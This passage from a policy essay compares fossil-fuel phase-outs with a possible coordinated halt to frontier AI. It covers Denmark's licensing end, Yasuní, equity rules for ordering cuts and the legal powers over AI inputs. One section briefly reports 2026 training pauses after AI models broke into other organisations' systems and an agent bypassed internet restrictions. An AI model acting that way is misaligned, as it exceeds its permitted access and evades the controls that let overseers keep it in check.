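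The companies also got something in return. Folketinget's *Bilag til Svar på KEF L 30 spm 4* (2021) reproduces a passage of the agreement in which the parties accepted that the industry needed stable and predictable terms up to 2050. Total welcomed the "clarity", according to Upstream's *Total welcomes 'clarity' of landmark Danish decision to end fossil fuel era* (2020). Companies could still obtain licences in small rounds and for blocks next to existing ones, according to *Clear framework for future oil and gas production in Denmark* (2020) by Nordsøfonden, the state oil company. Roughly 4,000 people's jobs depended on the industry, and the government promised €27 million in support for the affected area, according to IEA's *Denmark's oil and gas exploration ban*.

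In 2026 the government faced a harder choice, over a request from TotalEnergies (formerly Total) to extend its licences from 2042 to 2050. In February Samira Nawa, then an opposition spokesperson, called it completely unacceptable for the government even to consider this. She became climate minister after the March election, and by July her own government was considering it, according to B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026). Two of the governing parties wanted to avoid depending on gas from Russia or the Middle East.

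The state oil company estimates that an extension would bring in 26 to 48 billion kroner, two to four times the expected cost of the 2020 decision. Nawa has suggested that paying to offset the emissions could turn the gain into a loss. B.T.'s *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026) reports that the ministry expects nearly 6 million tonnes of extra emissions, while TotalEnergies expects 1.4 or 2.1 million, partly because it counts on efficiency measures that it has no duty to carry out. The government had still not decided in mid-November. According to B.T.'s *Minister* (2026), Nawa announced on 1 December that TotalEnergies had withdrawn its application to produce from Tyra Nord, one of the fields it wanted to develop.

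An extension to 2050 would probably not break Denmark's promise to the alliance, because the 2020 agreement already allows production until then. Like Britain's ban on new licences, the promise does not cover fields already under licence. In spring 2026 the Danish Energy Agency let INEOS develop the Hejre field, according to a campaign text in Head Topics' *Den danske regering tillader endnu mere klimaskadelig olie- og gasproduktion i Nordsøen*. The text gives the field's emissions as 47.5 million tonnes, well over half of what the 150 million barrels affected in 2020 would have caused.

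### What the alliance changed

New Zealand joined the alliance as an associate because of its 2018 ban on new offshore exploration. The government elected in October 2023 promised to repeal the ban, and the alliance warned that repeal would end New Zealand's membership. RNZ's *Government told after election it would have to quit fossil fuel group* (2025) reported that the climate minister, Simon Watts, told journalists he did not expect the country to have to leave. New Zealand left on 21 June 2025, and parliament repealed the ban soon afterwards.

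The alliance therefore enforced its condition, which is more than the treaty bloc could do if a member started drilling. But losing membership was too small a penalty to save the ban. The resources minister, Shane Jones, called the alliance "a women's knitting group" and said it had no binding power, according to B2B News' *NZ ends membership in Oil and Gas Pact* (2025). His government had set aside NZ$200 million to support new gas fields.

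It is difficult to name a licensing round that a member cancelled because of the alliance. Denmark had acted eleven months before the launch, New Zealand three years before and France four. Portugal is a possible exception, since it moved from associate to core member within a year. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *Redefining Climate Leadership* describes one of the alliance's aims as giving new commitments a home, and the alliance seems to have been better at this than at prompting new commitments. It also started a $10 million philanthropic fund to advise developing countries.

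The alliance may have more influence on members that are tempted to go back on their pledges. At COP31, where Nawa presented Denmark's plans for leaving fossil fuels, Danish campaigners said that Denmark's silence about the licences was undermining its position as a leader, according to B.T.'s *Danmark får kritik for at undergrave position som foregangsland* (2026). A government that co-chairs the alliance has a harder time ignoring that criticism. If Denmark refuses the extension and the money, the alliance will have a better claim to some of the credit.

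### Conditional and unconditional restraint

Denmark's cancellation is unconditional restraint, because it holds whatever other producers do. Under conditional restraint, a producer stops only while its rivals meet some condition. A producer can also stop to fix a fault, intending to resume afterwards.

Oil producers have for decades limited their output on condition that others do the same, though to raise prices. In March 2020 Russia refused to join a deeper production cut that Saudi Arabia wanted. Saudi Arabia responded by pumping more, and the price collapsed. About five weeks later the two governments and their partners agreed to withhold 9.7 million barrels a day, roughly a hundred times what the core members of the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance produce. The threat to resume production was credible because Saudi Arabia had just raised its own output.

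AI developers can also choose to stop their own production. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pledge mostly did not depend on rivals' behaviour, but the first version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up its AI. A 2024 revision also let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable protection.

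In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stopped alone would lose its influence once less careful rivals caught up.

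But a promise to pause that depends on having a lead fails when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. If two developers both promise to pause once they are six months ahead, at most one of them can pause, and neither will while they are level. If each instead promises to pause when the other does, and inspectors can check that they have, both can pause together. Saudi Arabia's threat in 2020 was closer to this reciprocal kind of promise.

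### The pauses of 2026 and what followed

The developers stopped some work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

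In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and this time it also paused their evaluation and inference with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause was meant to be temporary, since OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

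The pauses show that a leading developer can stop large projects at short notice, which weakens the claim that nobody could comply with a halt, but they don't show that rivals would follow. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause. Pausing for a repair also does little to make scaling disreputable, since the developer means to resume.

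On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that companies seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

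Outside evaluators may discover dangers, but a company that lets them in is not obliged to train less. If companies coordinated on pace, each would slow down only if the others did, and nobody has yet said by how much. Competitors who agree to hold back a product also normally risk breaking American competition law, so the companies would probably need the government's permission.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures limits the size of a training run, and the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October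 he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

The table classifies the main pledges by what they would make a producer do.

| Pledge | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's end to licensing rounds, 2020 | Unconditional | Still in force, with production allowed until 2050 |
| New Zealand's ban on offshore exploration, 2018 | Unconditional | Repealed in 2025 |
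| Colombia's halt on new contracts, 2022 | Unconditional | New president promised to revive exploration |
| OPEC and Russia's production cuts, 2020 | Conditional on rivals | Agreed after a price war |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Unconditional, with exceptions | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Conditional on a lead | No pause under it so far is known |
| Amodei's proposal to coordinate pace | Conditional on rivals | Support from Altman and Musk, no agreed limit |
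| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Stop for repairs | OpenAI's first ended within weeks; its second was open-ended |
| White House accord, 2026 | No limit on scaling | Oversight post created |

In these examples, unconditional pledges lasted only where the next government or management still wanted them. Denmark's pledge was backed by a deal among six political parties, while Anthropic could rewrite its own policy.

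### An AI club with a price of entry

States could form a stricter version of the alliance for frontier AI. Members would refuse to host training runs above a compute threshold, give them no public money, and set a date for ending any already under way on their territory. The rule would have to cover existing data centres, because a loophole like Denmark's for licensed fields would be much larger in AI. An operator can replace the chips in a finished building and train a far bigger model there without a new permit.

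The club should probably admit only governments that could otherwise host the AI development they promise to refuse. France would be a plausible founder, since it is already a core member of the oil alliance and its developer Mistral trains large models. Britain and Canada have developers or research laboratories, and Ireland's data centres use more than a fifth of its electricity. A government whose national developer had fallen behind might give up fairly little by joining, as Denmark did when Total withdrew. The club could let other governments attend without calling them members, so that its membership would include only governments that had given something up.

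Denmark's cost of 13 billion kroner was about 0.6% of one year's GDP. The same share of Dutch GDP is about €6 billion. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, so if refusing to supply frontier training cost it a fifth of its sales, it would lose about that much in a year. The Netherlands would want a much larger reward than good publicity.

Some suppliers would need to make their promises conditional. If South Korea stopped selling memory for frontier training, the American company Micron would take some of the orders, so South Korea could reasonably make its promise depend on a matching one from the United States. The Dutch company ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, so the Netherlands has a stronger reason to go first.

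## Who should stop first

Denmark could end its oil licensing rounds because oil had already become a small part of its income. Oil funds nearly all of Iraq's government budget, so a treaty covering both countries would need a rule for who stops when. A halt to frontier AI would also need such a rule, unless the United States and China could agree to stop on the same day.

### Principles for ordering a phase-out

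The UN climate convention of 1992 expects countries that emitted more in the past and have more money to act first. Muttitt and Kartha (2020) argue in *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction* that these criteria do not fit drilling and mining neatly. Oman is about as rich per person as Canada, but oil provides more than 70% of its public revenue and a negligible share of Canada's. Chad has a longer history of significant extraction than Mozambique, so it has more responsibility for past production. But it would find stopping harder, because oil pays for a quarter of its budget.

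Muttitt and Kartha also reject two simpler ways to decide who stops first. Leaving it to the market would keep the cheapest fields open longest, whatever happens to workers elsewhere. Letting the poorest countries stop last would favor those that most need the income, but many of their fields may never be profitable. Most of Tanzania's gas, for example, would need an oil price above $125 a barrel to break even.

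One proposal is to cut global extraction fast enough to hold warming to 1.5 °C, with a just transition for workers and communities. Under this proposal, cuts should come first where extraction mainly harms the people living nearby. Elsewhere, the countries that can stop with the least social disruption should stop fastest, and those most able to pay should cover the largest share of the costs.

How hard a phase-out is on a society depends on time as well as money. Germany had about 15,000 coal miners, 0.03% of its workforce, while China had 5.2 million, or 0.6%. If both countries could move the same share of their total workforce into new jobs each year, China would need twenty times as long. Saudi Arabia made diversification a priority from 1970 to 2000, but oil's share of its exports fell only from 95% to 85%.

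*An Equitable Phaseout of Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2023), published by the Civil Society Equity Review, a coalition of campaign groups, trade unions and charities, quantifies similar principles. It proposes immediately stopping extraction that violates human rights, even in countries that depend on it. It holds that nobody has a right to extract fossil fuels, so it divides up the burden of stopping rather than the remaining oil.

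Bouwer, Shapovalova and Fermeglia (2026) base *Towards a Principle-Based Framework for an Equitable Global Fossil Fuel Phase-Out* on established principles of international law. They would not blame countries for past extraction, because foreign companies often took the profits. They argue that countries that have already had their share should lead for that reason, whether or not they did anything wrong. They also distinguish a state's capacity to stop producing from its capacity to pay for others to stop.

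Bouwer and her co-authors want negotiators to write each country's burden into the treaty, because governments' own pledges under the Paris Agreement have been too weak. They accept that the largest emitters might then refuse to join.

### Turning capacity into end dates

The phase-out dates that Newell and his co-authors cited come from *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets* (Calverley and Anderson, 2022). Calverley and Anderson started with the IPCC's budget of 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. They subtracted two years of emissions and an allowance for making cement, leaving 361 billion tonnes in January 2022. They assigned 145 billion to coal, which left about 215 billion for oil and gas, or 9.9 years of production at the 2018 rate.

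They then sorted 88 producing countries into five groups by GDP per person, excluding income from oil and gas. This figure measures how much money a country would have for the transition once its wells closed. Qatar's is about $57,000, while Saudi Arabia's is less than $25,000.

If every group kept its present share of production, all five would have 9.9 years left. Calverley and Anderson moved 20% of the two richest groups' combined budget to the other three. The further a group's average income was from the overall average, the more it gave or received.

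| Group | Share of oil and gas output | Average GDP per person without oil and gas | Years of production after the transfer | Cut by 2030 | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest capacity, including the United States and Norway | 35% | $50,495 | 6.6 | 74% | 2034 |
| High capacity, including Saudi Arabia and Russia | 30% | $27,753 | 9.3 | 43% | 2039 |
| Medium capacity | 11% | $17,086 | 11.6 | 28% | 2043 |
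| Low capacity | 13% | $10,230 | 13.5 | 18% | 2045 |
| Lowest capacity | 11% | $3,605 | 15.9 | 14% | 2050 |

The 20% is a judgement. With smaller transfers, the poorer groups had to stop implausibly early, and with larger ones, the richer groups had to do so under the tighter carbon budgets. The dates were also based on cuts beginning in 2022. At the 2018 rate, production from 2022 to 2026 would have used up about half of the oil and gas budget, so the same method would give earlier dates now.

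The Civil Society Equity Review measures dependence more directly, as a country's reliance on extraction for energy, public revenue and jobs, and gives extra weight to dependence in poorer countries. The United States would end all extraction by 2031, and Iraq would have until 2050 to stop producing oil. China would stop producing oil and gas in 2031 and coal in 2034, because its economy depends little on extracting them. Under Calverley and Anderson's method, China is below the average for capacity, so it would have until at least 2043 for oil and gas. Both methods are meant to be fair, but their oil and gas deadlines for China are at least 12 years apart.

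The Equity Review also calculates that rich countries should provide at least $209 billion a year, with the United States paying 46.3%, or about $97 billion. France and Switzerland have almost no extraction to phase out, but they would also contribute because they grew rich by burning fuel that others extracted.

### Objections from rich and poor producers

Rich producers can object that their fields are often cheaper or cleaner than those that would stay open. Muttitt and Kartha concede that the order they propose might close a cheap Norwegian field before an expensive Nigerian one. More expensive fuel would hurt poor households most, since they spend the largest share of their income on energy. Bouwer and colleagues cite modelling by Pye and others, who suspect that the benefits of redistributing production "may be overstated".

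Rich countries also can't free much room in the carbon budget by going first, because countries outside the OECD extract 73% of the world's oil and 63% of its gas. Muttitt and Kartha calculated that if OECD countries stopped within five years and the rest over 25, emissions would still reach 340 billion tonnes, the entire budget remaining in 2020 for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. In practice, rich governments have mostly moved the other way. *Countries need to phase out fossil fuels* (Muttitt and Kartha, 2020) reports that Canada, the United States and Norway were supporting their own fossil fuel industries in 2020, when the pandemic had cut Nigeria's government spending by a quarter.

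Poor states that want to develop their first fields have a stronger complaint. They would have to leave their gas in the ground because others used up the carbon budget. They can also appeal to permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the legal principle that newly independent states invoked when they took control of their minerals from foreign companies.

The usual argument against opening new fields in poorer countries is that they would be a bad investment. Oil and gas projects often last 30 or 40 years, so a government that opened one now might have to close it before it had paid off. The carbon budget is also too small. According to research cited by Muttitt and Kartha, countries with low human development hold reserves roughly equal to the whole budget for 1.5 °C, so they could burn those reserves only if every other country stopped immediately.

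These replies are sound, but they provide no money to countries such as Mozambique. *A Fair Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Is Feasible* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bagchi et al., 2026) calls for historically high emitters to stop earlier and support developing countries that depend on fossil fuels. In 2024 developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for all climate purposes in developing countries. The Equity Review's minimum would use about 70% of that.

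### Yasuní: paying a state not to produce

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave three oilfields under Yasuní National Park undeveloped if other countries paid half of what the oil was worth. The fields, known together as ITT, held about 850 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. He asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, to be held in a UN-run trust fund, and promised to repay contributors if a later government drilled.

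The price was reasonable. Assuming the same leakage and emissions per barrel as in the earlier estimate for Denmark, donors would have paid about $19 per tonne of greenhouse gas avoided, compared with about $60 for Denmark. But by August 2013 the fund had received only about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target. Correa abandoned the offer that month, and production began in 2016.

One reason for the failure, according to Muttitt and Kartha, is that some donors feared other oil exporters would ask for the same. Ecuador tried to reassure them by proposing to limit such deals to sensitive tropical forests, which also limited the deals' climate benefit. The donors' worry was fair, because half the value of the world's oil output at $70 a barrel is about $1.3 trillion a year, six times the Equity Review's minimum. Muttitt and Kartha compare this to a "shadow virtual oil industry", in which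 vast sums are paid without any oil being traded. The Equity Review's figure is lower partly because it covers what poorer countries need for the transition, not the value of the oil.

Ecuadorians later voted to give up the oil without any payment. In the August 2023 referendum, 58.95% chose to keep it in the ground (Morales, 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*). Then-president Guillermo Lasso had argued that the revenue was crucial to the economy (TRT World, *Ecuadorians reject oil drilling in Amazon in historic vote*). The state oil company was supposed to dismantle its operations within months, but closed the first of 247 wells only a year later.

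In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to immediately stop production at an oil block in Yasuní National Park, to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who live in voluntary isolation. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that production continued during 2025, although a government report had acknowledged that oil operations threatened the two peoples' survival. In August 2026 the Waorani, another Indigenous people in the park, were demanding that the block be dismantled faster, according to La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026). Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) covered their protest in the town of Puyo.

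Stopping would have been much easier in 2007, when the fields had no wells and no budget relied on them. Voters were more willing to give up the income than the government was. Yearly payments for wells that stayed closed might have changed the government's calculation, and donors could have stopped paying if it broke the deal.

### Three rules for an AI halt

The fossil fuel principles suggest that either the leader in AI or the richest countries should stop first. Arms control suggests instead that everyone should stop together once inspectors confirm that a trigger has been met. The table is a reconstruction and uses Kenya as an example of a state without a frontier developer.

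| Rule | United States | China | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops first | Stops now | Stops on reaching the American level | Could in theory train up to the American level |
| The richest stop first | Stops now | Continues for years | Stops last |
| All stop together on a verified trigger | Stops when inspectors confirm that China is ready | Stops when inspectors confirm that the United States is ready | Accepts inspection of any large cluster |

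Requiring the richest countries to stop first would work badly for AI. Calverley and Anderson's method would give China at least nine more years of oil and gas production than the United States. Nine years is about fifteen times the average lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones, so China would overtake the halted American models long before it had to stop. Extra years of drilling in a poor country use a little more of the carbon budget, but extra years of training may produce a dangerous model.

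Economic dependence is an equally poor guide to who should stop first in AI. If it earned countries extra time, the United States could claim some because its stock market depends more on frontier scaling than any other, and more investment would strengthen the claim. Wealth is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays, though. Japan and Germany have few frontier models to give up, but they could contribute money, much as France and Switzerland would under the Equity Review's plan.

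If the leading country stops first, the pause can begin without an agreement. The United States could halt on its own, and frontier scaling would pause until somebody caught up. But the pause would then last only if China stopped on reaching the American level. The United States would want proof that it had, so inspectors would have to be in place within months.

A verified trigger deals with this problem at the start. In one version, the halt would begin when inspectors confirmed that both countries had declared their large clusters and could monitor what the chips were doing. Either government could prevent a halt by dragging out the inspections, so the agreement would need a deadline. In another version, the halt would begin when any developer's model showed a named ability, such as automating AI research. This might be easier to agree on because it wouldn't require anyone to stop today,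 but the model might already be dangerous by the time tests detected the ability.

Countries can stop together without giving up the same amount. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so that both ended with none. The equivalent for AI would be a common ceiling on training. But if the United States and China kept their existing models, as MIRI's draft allows, the United States would keep its lead indefinitely. China might more readily accept a ceiling at the level of the best American models, since it would have time to catch up. But such a ceiling would give the United States a reason to train another model before signing.

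A common ceiling with inspections looks like the best of these options. The leader would stop first because it would reach the ceiling first, and the followers would have committed in advance to the same limit.

### Why past responsibility counts for less in AI

Each tonne of carbon dioxide that the United States emitted in the past reduces how much Kenya can emit within a given limit on warming, but OpenAI's training of GPT-4 did not reduce how much computing power a Kenyan developer could safely use today.

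Research leaves latecomers somewhat less room, because better algorithms lower the safe cap for everyone. But it also made latecomers' own models cheaper, while past emissions brought the Pacific islands no comparable benefit.

AI companies also trained their models on text from all over the world, mostly without paying for it. This supports a claim to share in the benefits, but doesn't help decide who should stop first. Bouwer and colleagues argue that those who have had their share should lead, and this applies to AI better than an argument based on blame. The leading American companies already have valuable models to sell, so a halt would be easier for them than for a company still trying to build its first model.

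### Why a lead is a reason to stop and a reason to refuse

Suppose a dangerous model is *D* years ahead of the leader at the leader's present pace. A follower trails by *L* years and advances at a fraction *r* of that pace. If the follower stops alone, the leader still builds the model in *D* years. If the leader stops alone, the follower builds it in

(*D* + *L*) / *r* years.

Suppose the leader is two years from the model (*D*) and seven months ahead of the follower (*L*). If the leader stops and the follower keeps up the leader's old pace, the model arrives after 2.6 years instead of two. At 0.6 of that pace, it arrives after 4.3 years. So only the leader can delay the model by stopping alone, which is a good argument for it to stop first.

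The same calculation gives the leader a reason to refuse, because the follower would then build the dangerous model. An American president who stopped first would gain a delay of seven months, or perhaps two years, but risk China building the model first. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on whether anyone could control the model. If MIRI is right that nobody can, it hardly matters who builds it, and any delay is worth having. If a careful developer could control it, the president might reasonably care more about who builds it first. The disagreement is therefore about how hard the technical problem is, and arguing about fairness will not settle it.

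### What to offer states that forgo frontier AI

A state with no frontier AI developer would give up a future option rather than current income. Ecuador could point to known oilfields and ask for half their value, but nobody can estimate what a Kenyan frontier model would have been worth. Any state could also seek compensation for not building something it had no plans to build, and the leading states would face nearly two hundred claims. Offering a share of the benefits of AI would make more sense than paying for lost opportunities.

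The nearest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology. That offer helped fewer countries than the treaty implied, since only about thirty of its roughly 190 members run nuclear power stations. Access to existing AI models could be useful almost everywhere with an internet connection. If serving each regular user cost $2 a month, access for a billion people in poorer countries would cost $24 billion a year, roughly a ninth of what the Equity Review proposes for fossil fuels.

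But the supplier's government can cut off access to a model, as the US government did when it barred foreigners from a version of Mythos. Running copies on inspected clusters in the countries concerned would reduce this risk. It would also make the weights easier to steal, so it is better suited to models whose weights are already public than to models a government might later want to withdraw.

Non-nuclear members of the nuclear treaty accepted inspections at once, while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Their frustration helped produce the ban treaty of 2017. In an AI agreement, the leaders should therefore halt on the day everyone else's promises take effect. Outsiders also should not get the same benefits as members. India never joined the nuclear treaty and tested weapons in 1998, yet in 2008 the countries that supply nuclear technology allowed trade with it.

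A state might also ask for protection against those who kept the strongest models, for instance help defending its power grid against cyberattacks. Ukraine's experience suggests caution about such promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. The fuel arrived, but Russia invaded in 2014. A government that forgoes frontier AI would do better to ask for things it can use from the first year, such as computing power within its borders and long contracts for model access that the US government cannot cancel alone.

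## Who owns oil in the ground and who controls the inputs to frontier AI

A government can enforce a halt only if it has the legal power to make its companies stop. Most governments have that power over oil because the state owns the oil until a company extracts it. No state owns the inputs to a frontier AI model in the same way, so a government that wanted to halt AI development would have to rely on export controls, permits and emergency laws that legislators mostly wrote for other purposes.

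### Permanent sovereignty and the power to refuse

Permanent sovereignty over natural resources is the principle that each people decides what happens to the oil, minerals and other resources in its territory. Chile proposed it in 1952 as part of the right to self-determination, while the UN was drafting its human rights covenants. The General Assembly adopted a full declaration in December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. General Assembly resolutions are not binding in themselves, but the International Court of Justice recognised the principle as customary law in 2005.

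Paragraph 2 of *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963) lets each people set its own rules on the "authorization, restriction or prohibition" of extraction. The governments behind the resolution mostly wanted more control over foreign oil and mining companies, but the wording also covers a country that wants no drilling at all. It equally protects a country that wants to drill, so a treaty can limit production only in states that consent to it. In 2025, the court addressed the separate question of whether states have a duty to limit production.

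In most countries the state owns the oil and gas underground, regardless of who owns the land above. A company needs a licence to extract them. If the government refuses, it generally takes nothing from the company, because the company never had a right to the oil or gas.

The main exception is the United States, where a landowner usually owns the minerals too and can sell or lease them separately. Federal land and waters supply only about a quarter of American oil, so even a permanent leasing pause under Biden would not have affected most drilling. States can restrict drilling on private land, as New York did with its fracking ban, but the owners can argue in court that the state has taken their property.

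National oil companies produce more than half of the world's oil, and their governments can order them not to expand, without having to refuse a licence. In January 2024 the Saudi government told Aramco to drop its plan to raise capacity from 12 to 13 million barrels a day, and Aramco did.

State ownership also makes it expensive for governments to stop extracting oil. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. If it doesn't develop a field that would have earned $1 billion in profit, the treasury loses about $780 million and the companies about $220 million. The government that decides on the licence therefore bears most of the loss, and its finance ministry will probably object before any oil company does.

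### Rockhopper's claim against Italy

Refusing a licence is riskier when a company has already spent years working towards one. In August 2014 Rockhopper Exploration, a British company, bought the firms behind Ombrina Mare, an oil and gas field off Italy's Adriatic coast. Those firms held an exploration permit and had applied for a production concession in 2008. The case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc* puts the price at about €36 million.

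After a local campaign against Rockhopper's Ombrina Mare project, Italy restricted drilling within 12 miles of its coast and told the company it would not get the concession. By then the project had passed all required technical and environmental reviews, according to OE Digital's *Ombrina Mare Dispute*.

Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that lets foreign energy investors take governments to international arbitration. In August 2022 the tribunal decided that withholding the concession was an unlawful expropriation, according to Climate Case Chart. It awarded the company about €190 million plus interest, more than five times what Rockhopper had paid for the firms. The company had never held a right to produce the oil, so the award suggested that even refusing a concession could be expensive for a government.

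A review committee annulled the award in June 2025 because an arbitrator Rockhopper had appointed had not disclosed an old criminal conviction in Italy, although a court had later acquitted him, as Cuatrecasas explains. The committee did not decide whether Italy owed anything.

Rockhopper has since started a new arbitration and will receive €31 million from insurance it took out in 2024 against annulment of the award, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). The new tribunal may also have to decide whether Italy treated the company fairly, which the first tribunal left open, according to *The Rockhopper Annulment*. Italy withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty's 20-year sunset clause lets investors bring claims until 2036, according to City A.M.'s *Italian government told to pay oil and gas firm Rockhopper Exploration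 £160m*.

Slovenia did better. *Slovenia Defeats $684M Claim Over Fracking Ban* (Simson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a tribunal rejected a €598.7 million claim by the British company Ascent Resources over a 2022 ban on fracking. The tribunal also ordered Ascent and its subsidiary to pay €3 million of Slovenia's costs. Rockhopper's project had already passed its environmental reviews, but in 2019 Slovenia's environment agency required a full environmental assessment before it would issue permits for Ascent to frack wells at Petišovci. A court agreed with the agency, according to *Arbitraža zavrnila skoraj 600-milijonsko tožbo Ascent Resources proti Sloveniji* (2026). That may explain the different outcomes, although two tribunals can also read the same treaty differently.

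Many European governments have left the Energy Charter Treaty, and the EU's own withdrawal took effect in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *What Options Remain For Investor-State Arbitration Under The ECT?*. The treaty's sunset clause still protects older investments, so governments that ban drilling will face claims for years. Permanent sovereignty is little help against these claims, because under the 1962 declaration itself states must pay "appropriate compensation" for expropriation and are expected to honour their investment agreements.

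### Machines, factories and chip designs

In 2024 the Dutch company ASML sold 44 of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Its customers' factories are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so the Dutch government can require an export licence for nearly every sale. EU rules let a member state cite public security or human rights to control exports of goods that are not on the EU's common list. The Dutch government would have to argue that AI chips threaten public security even when the buyer is an ally.

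The United States can also influence these sales because the machines contain American parts. Refusing licences would stop new machines from reaching chipmakers, but installed machines would keep working as long as ASML serviced them.

Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, which makes most of the best AI chips, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in TSMC's American competitor Intel in August 2025. These stakes give the two governments less control than a state has over its national oil company. The US government, for instance, agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

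Conditions on public money may be more useful. Chipmakers that accepted American subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. A government could subsidise only factories whose owners agreed not to supply chips for frontier training, though a company as profitable as TSMC could do without the money.

Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia is the largest designer, and Google and others design their own chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exporting the best AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But export controls do not apply to a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas, and most frontier training takes place in the United States.

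The closest domestic power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct companies' production and collect information from them for national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Presidents have generally used the act to increase production of goods such as vaccines and weapons, and a court might not let them use it to forbid a product. Congress also has to renew the act periodically.

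### Data centres and electricity

AI companies own or rent their data centres, but they usually need public permission to build them. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause large data centres, for up to a year. During the pause, the state will issue discretionary permits for sites that use 50 megawatts or more only if the application was already complete (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). Like many places that have banned drilling, New York had little to lose, since the largest data centres had not been going there (AP, *New York won’t build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

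Texas had much more to lose. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's main grid, and said that projects that failed to comply would be refused a connection (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The same day the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Companies had requested more than five times the most power Texas had ever used at once, though regulators expect that many of these projects will never be built.

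In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Campaigners soon found that it was still approving some, and the agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November. The grid pause seems to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter laws.

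These orders show that even a state that had courted the AI industry can hold up the industry's construction plans within a day. They also show how much construction can still go ahead. The law firm Gibson Dunn stressed in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the August order was not a moratorium on development. Companies that generate their own power, or build in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, may escape it, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

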